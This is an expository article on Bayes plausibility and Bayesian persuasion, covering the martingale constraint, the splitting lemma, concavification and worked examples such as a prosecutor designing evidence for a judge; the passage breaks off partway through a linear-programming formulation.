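# Bayes plausibility and the distributions of beliefs and posterior means that information can produce

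## Beliefs, signals and the prior

Bayes plausibility is the condition that a person's possible beliefs after learning something, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, must average out to the belief they hold now. It applies to people who update by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Economists and game theorists use the condition to work out how information can change a rational person's opinions, and so how far someone who controls the information can steer that person's choices. The condition takes a few lines to prove, but its consequences differ a good deal depending on whether one looks at one person's full beliefs, a single number that summarises them, or the beliefs of several people together.

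### A test with two results

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has an infection. The unknown fact is the *state*. Here it is binary, with value 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. Before any test, the doctor believes the probability of infection is 0.3. This belief is the *prior*, a probability distribution over the states. Because the state is binary, one number is enough to describe the prior.

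A laboratory test comes back positive for 80 percent of infected patients and for 20 percent of uninfected ones. The result is a *signal*, a message whose probability depends on the state. The full rule, which gives the probability of each result in each state, is the *information structure*. (Usage varies: Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper from which much of the recent economics starts, call the whole rule a signal and each message a "signal realization".)

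For a hundred patients like this one, the expected counts are:

| | Infected | Not infected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Negative | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

To apply Bayes's rule here, the doctor reads along a row. Of the 38 patients with a positive result, 24 are infected, so a positive result raises the doctor's belief to 24/38, about 0.632. A negative result lowers it to 6/62, about 0.097. Each of these numbers is a *posterior*, the belief after the signal. Before the result arrives, the doctor knows only that the posterior will be 0.632 with probability 0.38 and 0.097 with probability 0.62. This is the *distribution of posteriors*, and most of the theory works with it directly. A test with ten possible readings would be worth exactly as much to the doctor if it led to the same two beliefs with the same probabilities.

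Now average the two posteriors:

$$0.38 \times \frac{24}{38} + 0.62 \times \frac{6}{62} = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.$$

The row totals cancel, leaving the infected patients with positive results plus those with negative results, which is all the infected patients. A more accurate test would only move patients from one row to the other, so it would change the spread of the posteriors but not their average of 0.3. A perfect test gives a posterior of 1 with probability 0.3 and of 0 with probability 0.7, while a worthless one always leaves the belief at 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example also has a prior of 0.3, and its posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which again averages 0.3.

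### Why the average cannot move

The cancellation does not depend on the numbers. Write $p(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$ and $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ for the probability of signal $s$ in that state. The overall probability of the signal is $P(s) = \sum_{\omega} \pi(s \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)$, and Bayes's rule gives the posterior as $\pi(s \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)/P(s)$. Multiply each posterior by the probability of reaching it and add up:

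$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)}{P(s)} = p(\omega)\sum_s \pi(s \mid \omega) = p(\omega).$$

The last step holds because some signal must arrive, so the probabilities of the signals in any given state sum to one.

This result is a special case of the law of iterated expectations, which also covers continuous signals and states. For any random quantity $Y$ with a finite average, the average of its conditional averages is its overall average: $E[E[Y \mid s]] = E[Y]$. If $Y$ is 1 when the state is "infected" and 0 otherwise, then $E[Y \mid s]$ is the posterior and $E[Y]$ is the prior.

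The law also applies when the state is a number with many possible values, such as the number of days a patient will need in hospital. The *posterior mean* is the expected value of the state under the posterior, and by the same argument its average must equal the mean of the prior. For a state coded 0 or 1, the posterior mean equals the posterior probability of 1.

With more than two states the constraint binds the whole distribution, not only its mean. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) has an example in which an analyst is unsure of the success rate $\theta$ of some process and holds a beta(2,2) prior, a hump-shaped density equal to $6\theta(1-\theta)$. The analyst plans to observe two trials. Zero, one or two successes then have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and they lead to three different posterior densities, beta(2,4), beta(3,3) and beta(4,2). Mixing these with their probabilities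 gives

$$6\theta(1-\theta)^3 + 12\theta^2(1-\theta)^2 + 6\theta^3(1-\theta) = 6\theta(1-\theta)\,[(1-\theta)+\theta]^2,$$

and since the square bracket equals 1, the prior comes back at every value of $\theta$.

Bayes plausibility limits how often a belief can make a large jump. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that a Bayesian can go from 5 percent to certainty at most 5 percent of the time. If it happened more often, the average posterior would exceed 5 percent even if every other posterior were zero. By the same reasoning, whatever the test, the doctor who starts at 0.3 can reach a belief of 0.6 or more with probability at most one half.

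Bayes plausibility also implies that evidence cannot be expected to push a belief in one direction. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which gives that constraint its title as a name, takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches. Fleeing was taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and staying as a sign that the devil had detained her. A judge who raises the probability of guilt in both cases has posteriors that all lie above the prior, so no weighted average of them can equal the prior.

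The constraint applies only to the average over both states, weighted by the agent's own prior. If the patient is infected, the doctor's expected posterior is $0.8 \times 0.632 + 0.2 \times 0.097$, or about 0.525. If the patient is not infected, it is about 0.204. Someone who already knew the truth would therefore expect the doctor's belief to move towards it, and only the weighted average, $0.3 \times 0.525 + 0.7 \times 0.204$, comes to 0.3. The economist Martin Cripps describes the requirement as belief updating being an "unconditional martingale", where "unconditional" means that the expectation is not conditioned on the true state. The expectation also depends on whose prior is used. An epidemiologist who thought half of such patients were infected would expect the doctor's belief to rise to about 0.364 on average. This is why most of the theory gives everyone a common prior.

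A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. Beliefs also form a martingale when information arrives in stages. As Renault (2018) writes in the encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, "the expectation of what I will know tomorrow is what I know today". Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin, whose belief that both will land heads starts at 25 percent. After the first toss, the belief moves to 50 percent or zero with equal chances, and from 50 percent it moves to 100 percent or zero, again with equal chances.

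Mansuy (2009), in *The Origins of the Word "Martingale"*, traces the mathematical use of *martingale* to the thesis of the French probabilist Jean Ville. Ville took the word from gamblers, who used it for a system of play, typically doubling the stake after every loss. The American probabilist Joseph Doob reviewed the thesis and brought the word into English. Economists now speak of the *martingale constraint* on an agent's beliefs, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it satisfies this constraint, meaning that its average equals the prior.

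### The feasibility question

The reasoning so far goes from an information structure to the beliefs it produces. Much of the theory is about the reverse problem of determining whether any information structure could have produced a given distribution of beliefs. If one could, the distribution is *feasible*. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem for an analyst who observes a prior and a distribution of posteriors, but not what the agents learned, and wants to know whether Bayesian updating could account for the beliefs. Someone designing a test or a disclosure rule needs the same answer to know which distributions of beliefs they can choose from.

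The martingale constraint is the only restriction on the distribution of one agent's full posterior, so a distribution is feasible if and only if it is Bayes plausible.

Having the right average does not guarantee that a distribution of one agent's posterior mean can be produced by information. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider a posterior mean that is −1 half the time and 1 half the time. Its average is 0, which matches the prior mean. But a posterior mean of 1 requires certainty that the state is 1, and an agent who updates correctly can be certain of that at most a third of the time, because the state is 1 only that often. No information structure therefore produces this distribution. The range of states and their prior probabilities limit how far posterior means can spread. *Not Strassen's theorem* (Sinander, 2026) proves that a distribution of posterior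 means is possible exactly when it is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, which means it can be obtained by pooling some of the prior's probability at averages.

With several agents, an information structure has to give the probability of every combination of signals. Take two doctors who share the prior of 0.3. If both read the same test result, both have a posterior of 0.632 with probability 0.38 and both have 0.097 with probability 0.62. If each runs a separate test of the same quality, and the two tests err independently, both have 0.632 with probability 0.22, both have 0.097 with probability 0.46, and they disagree with probability 0.32. Each doctor has the same distribution of posteriors in both cases, but the joint distribution differs. For an information structure to produce a given joint distribution, it is necessary but not sufficient that each agent's posteriors satisfy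 the martingale constraint.

### Senders, receivers and commitment

In a persuasion problem, a *sender* chooses the information structure, and a *receiver* sees the signal, updates and acts. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction, and the receiver is a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the outcome in full. This assumption, called *commitment*, means that the sender chooses the information structure openly and in advance and cannot later distort or hide the result. It is a strong assumption, and it distinguishes the problem from models of cheap talk, in which an informed party may say anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it fits some real cases fairly well, including schools that commit to a coarse grading policy and drug trials whose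 design a company must submit before collecting any data. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds the example of Google giving drivers noisy traffic information to reduce congestion. The mathematics does not require a real sender. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, prefer to treat the designer as a metaphor that lets an analyst describe what might happen in a game under many different information structures.

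### Where the ideas came from

The statistician David Blackwell gave the one-agent result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), while studying when one experiment is more informative than another for every decision a statistician might face. To compare experiments with quite different outcomes, Blackwell replaced each with a standard version whose outcome is a list of $N$ probabilities, one for each of $N$ possible states. These are the posteriors of someone who initially thought all $N$ states equally likely. Blackwell then observed that the standard experiments correspond to the probability distributions over such lists with mean $(1/N, \dots, 1/N)$. This correspondence is the martingale constraint for a uniform prior, together with its converse.

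Game theorists came to Bayes plausibility through arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on negotiations in which neither side knew the other's arsenal. They modeled these as a repeated game whose players are unsure which game they are playing. In the simplest version, one player knows and the other has to learn from the first player's moves, so every move is also a signal. In one example that Renault retells, two states are equally likely, and the informed player picks the top row with probability 3/4 in the first state and 1/4 in the second, then keeps playing the chosen row. The opponent's belief that the first state holds moves from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability. Aumann and Maschler's "splitting lemma" established that the informed player can bring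 about any distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior. The reports were hard to find for decades. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls seeing them cited in 1978 and having to get copies from a colleague. They were published in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1*.

In the same year, statisticians studied the version with several agents as a problem about expert advice. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who started with the same beliefs as the decision maker and has since learned more. Before the decision maker hears the expert's forecast, it is a random quantity whose expectation must equal the decision maker's current probability. With two experts, the decision maker needs a rule for combining their forecasts. The paper works out when such a rule and the assumed joint distribution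 of the forecasts can both come from a single underlying probability distribution. If they can, they are "coherent", the probabilists' word for what economists call feasible. An insurer faces the same problem when it knows the accident rates for 42-year-olds (11 percent in the paper's illustration) and for travelling salesmen (18 percent) and must quote a premium to a 42-year-old travelling salesman.

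Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that others had noticed the constraint before them, and that Aumann and Maschler's methods were very close to their own. They added a general statement of the sender's problem as a choice among Bayes-plausible distributions. The statisticians' work on several experts took longer to reach economics. Arieli and colleagues, who studied joint beliefs in 2020, remarked that economic theorists seemed to know little of this work, and thanked the probabilist Jim Pitman for introducing them to it.

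## One receiver: only the average belief is fixed

For any list of beliefs and probabilities that averages to the prior, some test produces exactly that list. This is Aumann and Maschler's *splitting lemma*, the converse of the martingale constraint. The proof consists of writing down the test.

### Writing the test down

Take a finite set of states, each with a positive prior probability $p(\omega)$, and choose target posteriors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$. Let $\tau(\mu_s)$ be the probability with which the receiver should end up at $\mu_s$. Suppose the targets are Bayes plausible, so that $\sum_s \tau(\mu_s)\,\mu_s(\omega) = p(\omega)$ for every state. Kamenica and Gentzkow assign one signal to each target and set

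$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_s)}{p(\omega)}.$$

This is Bayes's rule solved for the likelihood. The numerator is the joint probability of state $\omega$ and signal $s$ under the plan, and dividing it by the probability of the state gives the conditional probability of $s$ given $\omega$.

Two things need checking, and Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, goes through both. The numbers $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ must form a probability distribution in each state. None of them is negative, and they add up to

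$$\sum_s \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_s)}{p(\omega)} = \frac{p(\omega)}{p(\omega)} = 1.$$

The signal must also lead to the intended belief. Its overall probability is $\sum_\omega \pi(s \mid \omega)\,p(\omega) = \tau(\mu_s)\sum_\omega \mu_s(\omega) = \tau(\mu_s)$, as planned. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)}{\tau(\mu_s)} = \mu_s(\omega),$$

which completes the proof.

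The construction uses Bayes plausibility only in the first check, but fails without it. For example, a test that always raised the doctor's belief from 0.3 to 0.6 would have to give its one result to infected patients with probability $0.6/0.3 = 2$.

Now suppose a laboratory wants to report infection as "unlikely", "possible" or "probable", and wants these reports to leave the doctor at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. It plans to issue them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is $0.05 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.30$, so the plan is feasible, and the formula gives the test:

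| Report | Posterior | Overall probability | Probability if infected | Probability if not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 9/14 |
| Possible | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8/15 | 12/35 |
| Probable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3/10 | 1/70 |

Each of the last two columns adds up to 1. Among 100 patients, the laboratory reports "unlikely" for 50, of whom 5 are infected, "possible" for 40, of whom 16 are infected, and "probable" for 10, of whom 9 are infected.

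*Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) states both directions in a single lemma. A designer can first choose a set of posteriors with weights, then use the formula to recover the signals.

The lemma assumes that the designer can run any test, including a perfect one. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this assumption is weaker than it looks, because one can redefine the state as the result of the most informative test available. If the laboratory's best test is the two-result test from the previous section, the state becomes the test result, positive or negative, with prior probabilities 0.38 and 0.62. The laboratory can then add noise to that result to produce any distribution of beliefs about infection that averages 0.3 and stays between 0.097 and 0.632.

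### Beliefs in each state

A sender may care not only about how often the receiver holds a belief but also about the state in which the receiver holds it. A company selling a drug might want doctors to be confident in it mainly when it works, to avoid lawsuits. It might seem that the overall distribution of posteriors leaves this open. It does not, as Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, explain. Write $\tau^\omega(\mu)$ for the probability of belief $\mu$ when the state is $\omega$. Then

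$$\tau^\omega(\mu) = \frac{\mu(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\,\tau(\mu).$$

The formula holds because the beliefs are correct on average. When the receiver holds belief $\mu$, the state is $\omega$ with probability $\mu(\omega)$, so $\mu$ and $\omega$ occur together with probability $\mu(\omega)\,\tau(\mu)$. Dividing by $p(\omega)$ gives the formula. For a binary state with prior $p$ and posterior $x$, the weights are $x/p$ in state 1 and $(1-x)/(1-p)$ in state 0.

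This is the construction from the splitting lemma, but it now applies to every information structure. If a test gives the doctor beliefs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then among infected patients it must produce those beliefs with probabilities 1/6, 8/15 and 3/10.

The weights also give the doctor's average belief when the patient is in fact infected:

$$\sum_x x \cdot \frac{x}{p}\,\tau(x) = \frac{E[x^2]}{p} = p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{p}.$$

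When a state is true, information therefore raises the average belief in it by the variance of the posterior divided by the prior. With the three reports, $E[x^2] = 0.15$, so the doctor's average belief for infected patients is 0.5.

With a binary state, an observer who knows the distribution of beliefs in one state can work out the rest. The distribution among infected patients gives the probability of each belief $x > 0$ as $\tau(x) = p\,\tau^1(x)/x$, and any remaining probability is on the belief 0. With three or more states, the same calculation gives the probability of every posterior that assigns the observed state a positive probability, but not how the remaining probability is divided among posteriors that rule that state out.

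### Persuasion as a choice of beliefs

Let the receiver's payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$ be $u(a,\omega)$ and the sender's be $v(a,\omega)$. At belief $\mu$ the receiver takes an action $\hat a(\mu)$ that maximises their expected payoff. For now, assume that a receiver who is indifferent takes whichever of the best actions the sender prefers. The sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$ is then

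$$\hat v(\mu) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,v(\hat a(\mu),\omega).$$

This uses the same $\mu$ for the sender and the receiver, which is valid because they share a prior. The two parties' interests affect the choice of information only through $\hat v$. If an information structure produces the distribution $\tau$, the sender's expected payoff is the average of $\hat v$ under $\tau$, even if the payoff depends on the state.

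Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 1 establishes that the following three statements are equivalent for any number $v^*$:

1. Some information structure gives the sender an expected payoff of $v^*$.
2. Some information structure whose signals are recommended actions, which the receiver always follows, gives the sender $v^*$.
3. Some Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors has an average $\hat v$ equal to $v^*$.

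The splitting lemma connects the first and third statements. The second follows from the first by replacing each signal with the action it leads to. Suppose two signals both lead the judge to convict, and the prosecutor instead reports only "convict" for both. The judge's new belief is a weighted average of the two old ones. The judge's expected payoff from each verdict is linear in the probability of guilt, so a verdict that was best at both old beliefs is still best at their average. A sender therefore never needs more signals than the receiver has actions.

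The sender's problem becomes

$$\max_\tau \; E_\tau[\hat v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\tau[\mu] = p,$$

and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when some Bayes-plausible $\tau$ gives an average above $\hat v(p)$, the payoff from silence.

With a binary state, the solution can be seen on the graph of $\hat v$ over the interval from 0 to 1. If the sender splits the prior into two posteriors, the average belief and the average payoff form a point on the straight line joining two points of the graph. Bayes plausibility requires this point to be directly above the prior. With more posteriors, the point must still be above the prior, but it can lie anywhere in the *convex hull* of the graph, which is the set of all weighted averages of the graph's points. The most the sender can get is therefore the height of the top of this hull at the prior, written $V(p)$.

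As the prior varies, $V$ traces out the *concave closure* of $\hat v$, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. To see that $V$ is concave, take two priors and a mixture of them. The sender could split the mixture into the two priors and then proceed optimally from each, so the value at the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two values. To see that no smaller concave function will do, let $g$ be any concave function on or above $\hat v$. For every Bayes-plausible $\tau$,

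$$E_\tau[\hat v(\mu)] \le E_\tau[g(\mu)] \le g(E_\tau[\mu]) = g(p),$$

where the second inequality is Jensen's inequality for concave functions. The sender's best payoff $V(p)$ therefore cannot exceed $g(p)$. Aumann and Maschler had called $V$ the "concavification" of $\hat v$, and many economists still use their word for the whole method.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when her belief $x$ that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5. The prosecutor receives 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's expected payoff $\hat v(x)$ is therefore 0 when $x < 0.5$ and 1 when $x \geq 0.5$.

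If the prosecutor presents no evidence, the judge's belief in guilt stays at 0.3 and the judge always acquits. If an investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. Liang shows how the prosecutor can get more convictions by picturing ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent, whom the investigation sorts into two bins labelled "convict" and "acquit". Under full disclosure, the convict bin contains only the three guilty defendants. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into it, the judge assigns probability 3/4 to the guilt of anyone in that bin and still convicts. With two innocent defendants in the bin the belief is 3/5, and with three it is 1/2, which is just enough to convict. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, and the judge would acquit everyone in the bin.

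The best investigation therefore produces a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a belief of 0 with probability 0.4. The splitting formula turns these beliefs into an investigation:

| | If guilty | If innocent |
|---|---|---|
| "Convict" | $0.5 \times 0.6/0.3 = 1$ | $0.5 \times 0.6/0.7 = 3/7$ |
| "Acquit" | $0 \times 0.4/0.3 = 0$ | $1 \times 0.4/0.7 = 4/7$ |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. No verdict is a mistake given the evidence. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation, because the verdicts are right for seven defendants in ten (three guilty and four innocent), the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

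No Bayes-plausible distribution can raise the conviction rate above 60 percent, because the line $2x$ lies on or above $\hat v(x)$ everywhere. The line is at least 1 when the judge convicts and at least 0 otherwise. The average of $\hat v$ therefore cannot exceed the average of $2x$, which is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ for every Bayes-plausible distribution. The concave closure is $V(x) = 2x$ up to 0.5 and 1 above that.

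Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, interpret such a line as a set of prices for the states. They compare the sender to a producer who owns a stock of resources, one for each state, and combines them into beliefs that earn income. In the prosecutor's case, the line $2x$ puts a price of 2 on a guilty defendant and 0 on an innocent one. Each guilty defendant yields two convictions, because the prosecutor can group one innocent defendant with each guilty one and the judge will convict both. An extra innocent defendant adds no convictions, because the prosecutor already has more innocent defendants than can be grouped this way.

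The prosecutor's gain over full disclosure depends heavily on the judge's standard of proof. If the judge convicts only at a belief of 0.9 or more, the same argument gives a maximum conviction rate of $0.3/0.9$, or one third, and the gain falls from 30 percentage points to 3.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize two features of the optimal investigation. First, when the judge acquits, which is what the prosecutor least wants, the judge is certain of innocence. If any guilty defendants were acquitted, the prosecutor could gain convictions by moving them to the group the judge convicts. Second, when the judge convicts, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Otherwise the prosecutor could add more innocent defendants to that group and still get convictions. In general, if an optimal signal leads the receiver to take an action that the sender ranks last in every state, the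 receiver is certain that this action is right. And if the sender benefits from persuasion and the receiver has finitely many actions, then the receiver is indifferent between two actions at any optimal posterior that leaves every state possible. This second result requires an assumption that rules out certain coincidental ties in the sender's preferences.

#### What if the judge breaks ties the other way?

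The 60 percent figure relies on the judge convicting when indifferent, but dropping that assumption changes little in this example. The prosecutor could instead aim for a belief of 0.51, which the judge can reach with probability $0.3/0.51$, about 58.8 percent. Aiming closer to 0.5 would bring the probability of conviction as close to 60 percent as desired.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) modifies the example so that tie-breaking does matter. The judge can now acquit or impose either life imprisonment or death, and regards the two sentences as equally good for a guilty defendant. The prosecutor values life imprisonment at 1, acquittal at 0 and death at −1. With a prior of 0.25, the standard solution again produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5, now with equal probability. If the judge chooses the sentence that the prosecutor prefers, the expected payoff is 0.5.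 If the judge chooses death instead, the same investigation gives −0.5, and the prosecutor would do better to present nothing. Making the judge more certain of guilt does not help, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief.

Such cases are exceptional. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique if every action that is ever optimal for the receiver is the only optimal action at some belief. Almost any small change to the judge's payoffs in the modified example would restore this condition.

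### When the sender gains

The sender gains from providing information when $V(p)$ exceeds $\hat v(p)$. If $\hat v$ is concave, it equals its own concave closure, so the sender cannot gain at any prior. If $\hat v$ is convex and not a straight line, spreading beliefs always helps, so full disclosure is best. The prosecutor's step function is neither concave nor convex.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that does not require drawing $\hat v$. It starts from the *default action*, the one the receiver takes at the prior. They say there is information the sender would share if, for some belief, a sender who privately held it would want the receiver to hold it too rather than take the default action. If there is no such belief, persuasion cannot help the sender. If there is one, and the receiver prefers the default action at the prior by some positive margin, the sender gains from persuasion.

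To prove the second claim, we can split the prior between the belief that the sender would share and a belief on the other side of the prior, close enough to it that the receiver still takes the default action. The sender's payoff from any fixed action is linear in beliefs, so a split that left the action unchanged would not affect the sender's expected payoff. This split changes the action only at the belief the sender would share, where the sender prefers the new action, so the sender gains. In the courtroom, the prosecutor would share a belief of 0.5, and the judge acquits at every belief near the prior of 0.3.

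With finitely many actions, a receiver is indifferent at the prior only by coincidence. The sender can therefore almost always gain if there is any information they would share. The gain may be small, and Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that it may shrink towards zero as the number of actions grows.

For a binary state, straight lines settle when each extreme policy is best:

- *Full disclosure* is optimal if and only if $\hat v(x) \le (1-x)\,\hat v(0) + x\,\hat v(1)$ for every $x$. The graph must not rise above the straight line between its two endpoints.
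- *Silence* is optimal if and only if some straight line passes through the graph at the prior and lies on or above the graph everywhere.

Dworczak and Kolotilin state both conditions for general state spaces, with planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts in place of lines. The conditions are always sufficient. They are also necessary when there are finitely many states, all with positive prior probability, but may not be when there are infinitely many states, unless $\hat v$ is well behaved. The condition for full disclosure does not depend on the prior, so if full disclosure is optimal from one prior that leaves every state possible, it is optimal from every such prior.

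Whether silence is optimal depends on the whole graph of the sender's payoff, not just the part near the prior. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) describes silence as optimal "precisely when" the sender's payoff is locally concave at the prior, but this is not true in general. The prosecutor's payoff is constant around the prior of 0.3, and so locally concave, yet the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent by using a belief of 0.5.

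Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows how preferences can lead to one extreme or the other. A politician wants the policy $a$ to match an unknown state $\omega$ and chooses the expected state. A lobbyist who commissions a study wants the policy to equal $\alpha\omega + (1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is a fixed target and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the lobbyist's ideal follows the facts. Both parties suffer a loss equal to the squared distance from their ideal policy. For a binary state coded 0 or 1, expanding the square gives

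$$\hat v(x) = (2\alpha - 1)\,x^2 + \text{terms linear in } x.$$

Bayes plausibility fixes the average of $x$, so the linear terms have the same average whatever the study, and only the first term can affect the choice. If $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2, $\hat v$ is convex and the lobbyist should fund a fully revealing study. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, $\hat v$ is concave and the lobbyist should fund none. At 1/2, all studies are equally good. The target $\omega^*$ appears only in the linear terms, so a lobbyist with an extreme target should commission the same study as one with a moderate target. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the model does not explain why industry-funded studies so often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that actual payoffs may differ from those in the model.

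Between the extremes, the sender must choose which points on the graph to aim for, and a small change in payoffs can greatly change the best choice. Suppose a judge acquits below a belief of 0.25, gives a light sentence from 0.25 up to 0.75, and gives a heavy sentence at 0.75 or above. The prosecutor values a heavy sentence at 1 and a light one at $b$, and the prior is 0.2. Aiming for 0.25 succeeds with probability 0.8, so it is worth $0.8b$. Aiming for 0.75 succeeds with probability $0.2/0.75$, so it is worth about 0.267. As $b$ rises past 1/3, the best investigation switches from one that occasionally produces strong evidence to one that usually produces weak evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* finds similar jumps in a model where an organisation manages the bias of the person it informs.

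### Why two posteriors are enough

The best investigation in the courtroom produces only two beliefs. A sender facing a binary state never needs more than two, no matter how many actions the receiver has or what the payoffs are. The explanation uses *extreme points*, which become more important when the feasible distributions are harder to describe.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The Bayes-plausible distributions form a convex set, since mixing two distributions with average $p$ gives another with average $p$. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. For example, the extreme points of a square are its four corners.

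The laboratory's three reports do not give an extreme point. Starting from beliefs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the laboratory could take probability away from the middle belief and divide it between the outer two, in the ratio five to three, without changing the average. It could also move probability the other way. Continuing in each direction until one belief disappears gives two distributions:

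| | Belief 0.1 | Belief 0.4 | Belief 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First alternative | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| Second alternative | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The original is a mixture of the alternatives, with weight 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. A sender's payoff from the original is the same weighted average of the payoffs from the alternatives. At least one alternative must therefore be at least as good as the original, so the sender can drop a report without loss.

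The same argument works for any three beliefs, because the middle one is always an average of the outer two. With only two beliefs, no such shift is possible, because the requirement that they average $p$ determines both probabilities. For one agent and a binary state, the extreme points are therefore the distributions with one or two posteriors. With two or more agents who share a prior, Arieli and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper on joint beliefs that some extreme points have infinitely many posteriors.

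The sender's expected payoff is linear in $\tau$, so a mixture of distributions earns the same mixture of their payoffs. *Bauer's maximum principle* guarantees that such an objective reaches its maximum at an extreme point if the convex set is compact and the objective does not drop suddenly in the limit. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle as a starting point. The set of Bayes-plausible distributions is compact, so sequences in it cannot converge to a limit outside it, and the assumption that ties go the sender's way prevents the objective from dropping in the limit. Other distributions may also be optimal, but the sender can reach the maximum payoff by considering only extreme points.

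With more than two states, "at most two posteriors" generalises to *affine independence*. Beliefs are affinely independent if none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Three beliefs are then affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four never are. According to Kleiner and colleagues, a 1988 result by Winkler implies that the extreme Bayes-plausible distributions have affinely independent posteriors. *Information Design for Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that deleting posteriors and reweighting the rest can turn any Bayes-plausible distribution with finitely many posteriors into one whose posteriors are affinely independent, as in the table above.

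With $n$ states, the sender therefore needs at most $n$ posteriors. In the 2009 working-paper version of their article, Kamenica and Gentzkow state the result in terms of actions: an optimal scheme never needs to induce more actions than there are states. The bound cannot be lowered in general. For example, if the sender earns money only when the receiver becomes certain of the state, three states require three posteriors.

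*Constrained Information Design* finds that with $N$ states and $K$ extra constraints on the sender, an optimal information structure needs at most $N + K$ posteriors. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) studies one such constraint, a cap on the amount of information transmitted, so its bound is the smaller of $N + 1$ and the number of actions. Aybas and Turkel (2020), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, consider a sender who may use only $k$ messages. The sender's value is the highest point above the prior that an average of at most $k$ points on the graph can reach. If $k$ is smaller than the number of states, this value can be strictly below the concave closure.

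### What stays hard with many states

With one receiver, it is easy to check whether a distribution of beliefs is feasible, however many states there are. Finding the best feasible distribution becomes difficult when there are many states, because it requires the concave closure of a function of many variables.

A belief about $n$ states consists of $n-1$ free numbers, so $\hat v$ is a curve for two states and a surface for three. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that it is easy to draw only in these two cases. Numerical search also quickly gets harder as the number of states grows. Evaluating $\hat v$ at every belief whose probabilities are whole percentages takes 101 evaluations for two states, 5,151 for three, and more than four trillion for ten. With ten states, the computer must then find the best combination of up to ten of those beliefs. Dworczak and Kolotilin describe concavification as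 "conceptually attractive" but "not always a tractable approach".

The number of states is not a serious problem if the receiver has only a few actions. By Proposition 1, the sender can restrict attention to recommendations. Let $q(a,\omega)$ be the probability that the state is $\omega$ and the sender recommends $a$. The sender then solves

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{a,\omega} q(a,\omega)\,v(a,\omega)$$

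subject to two sets of conditions:

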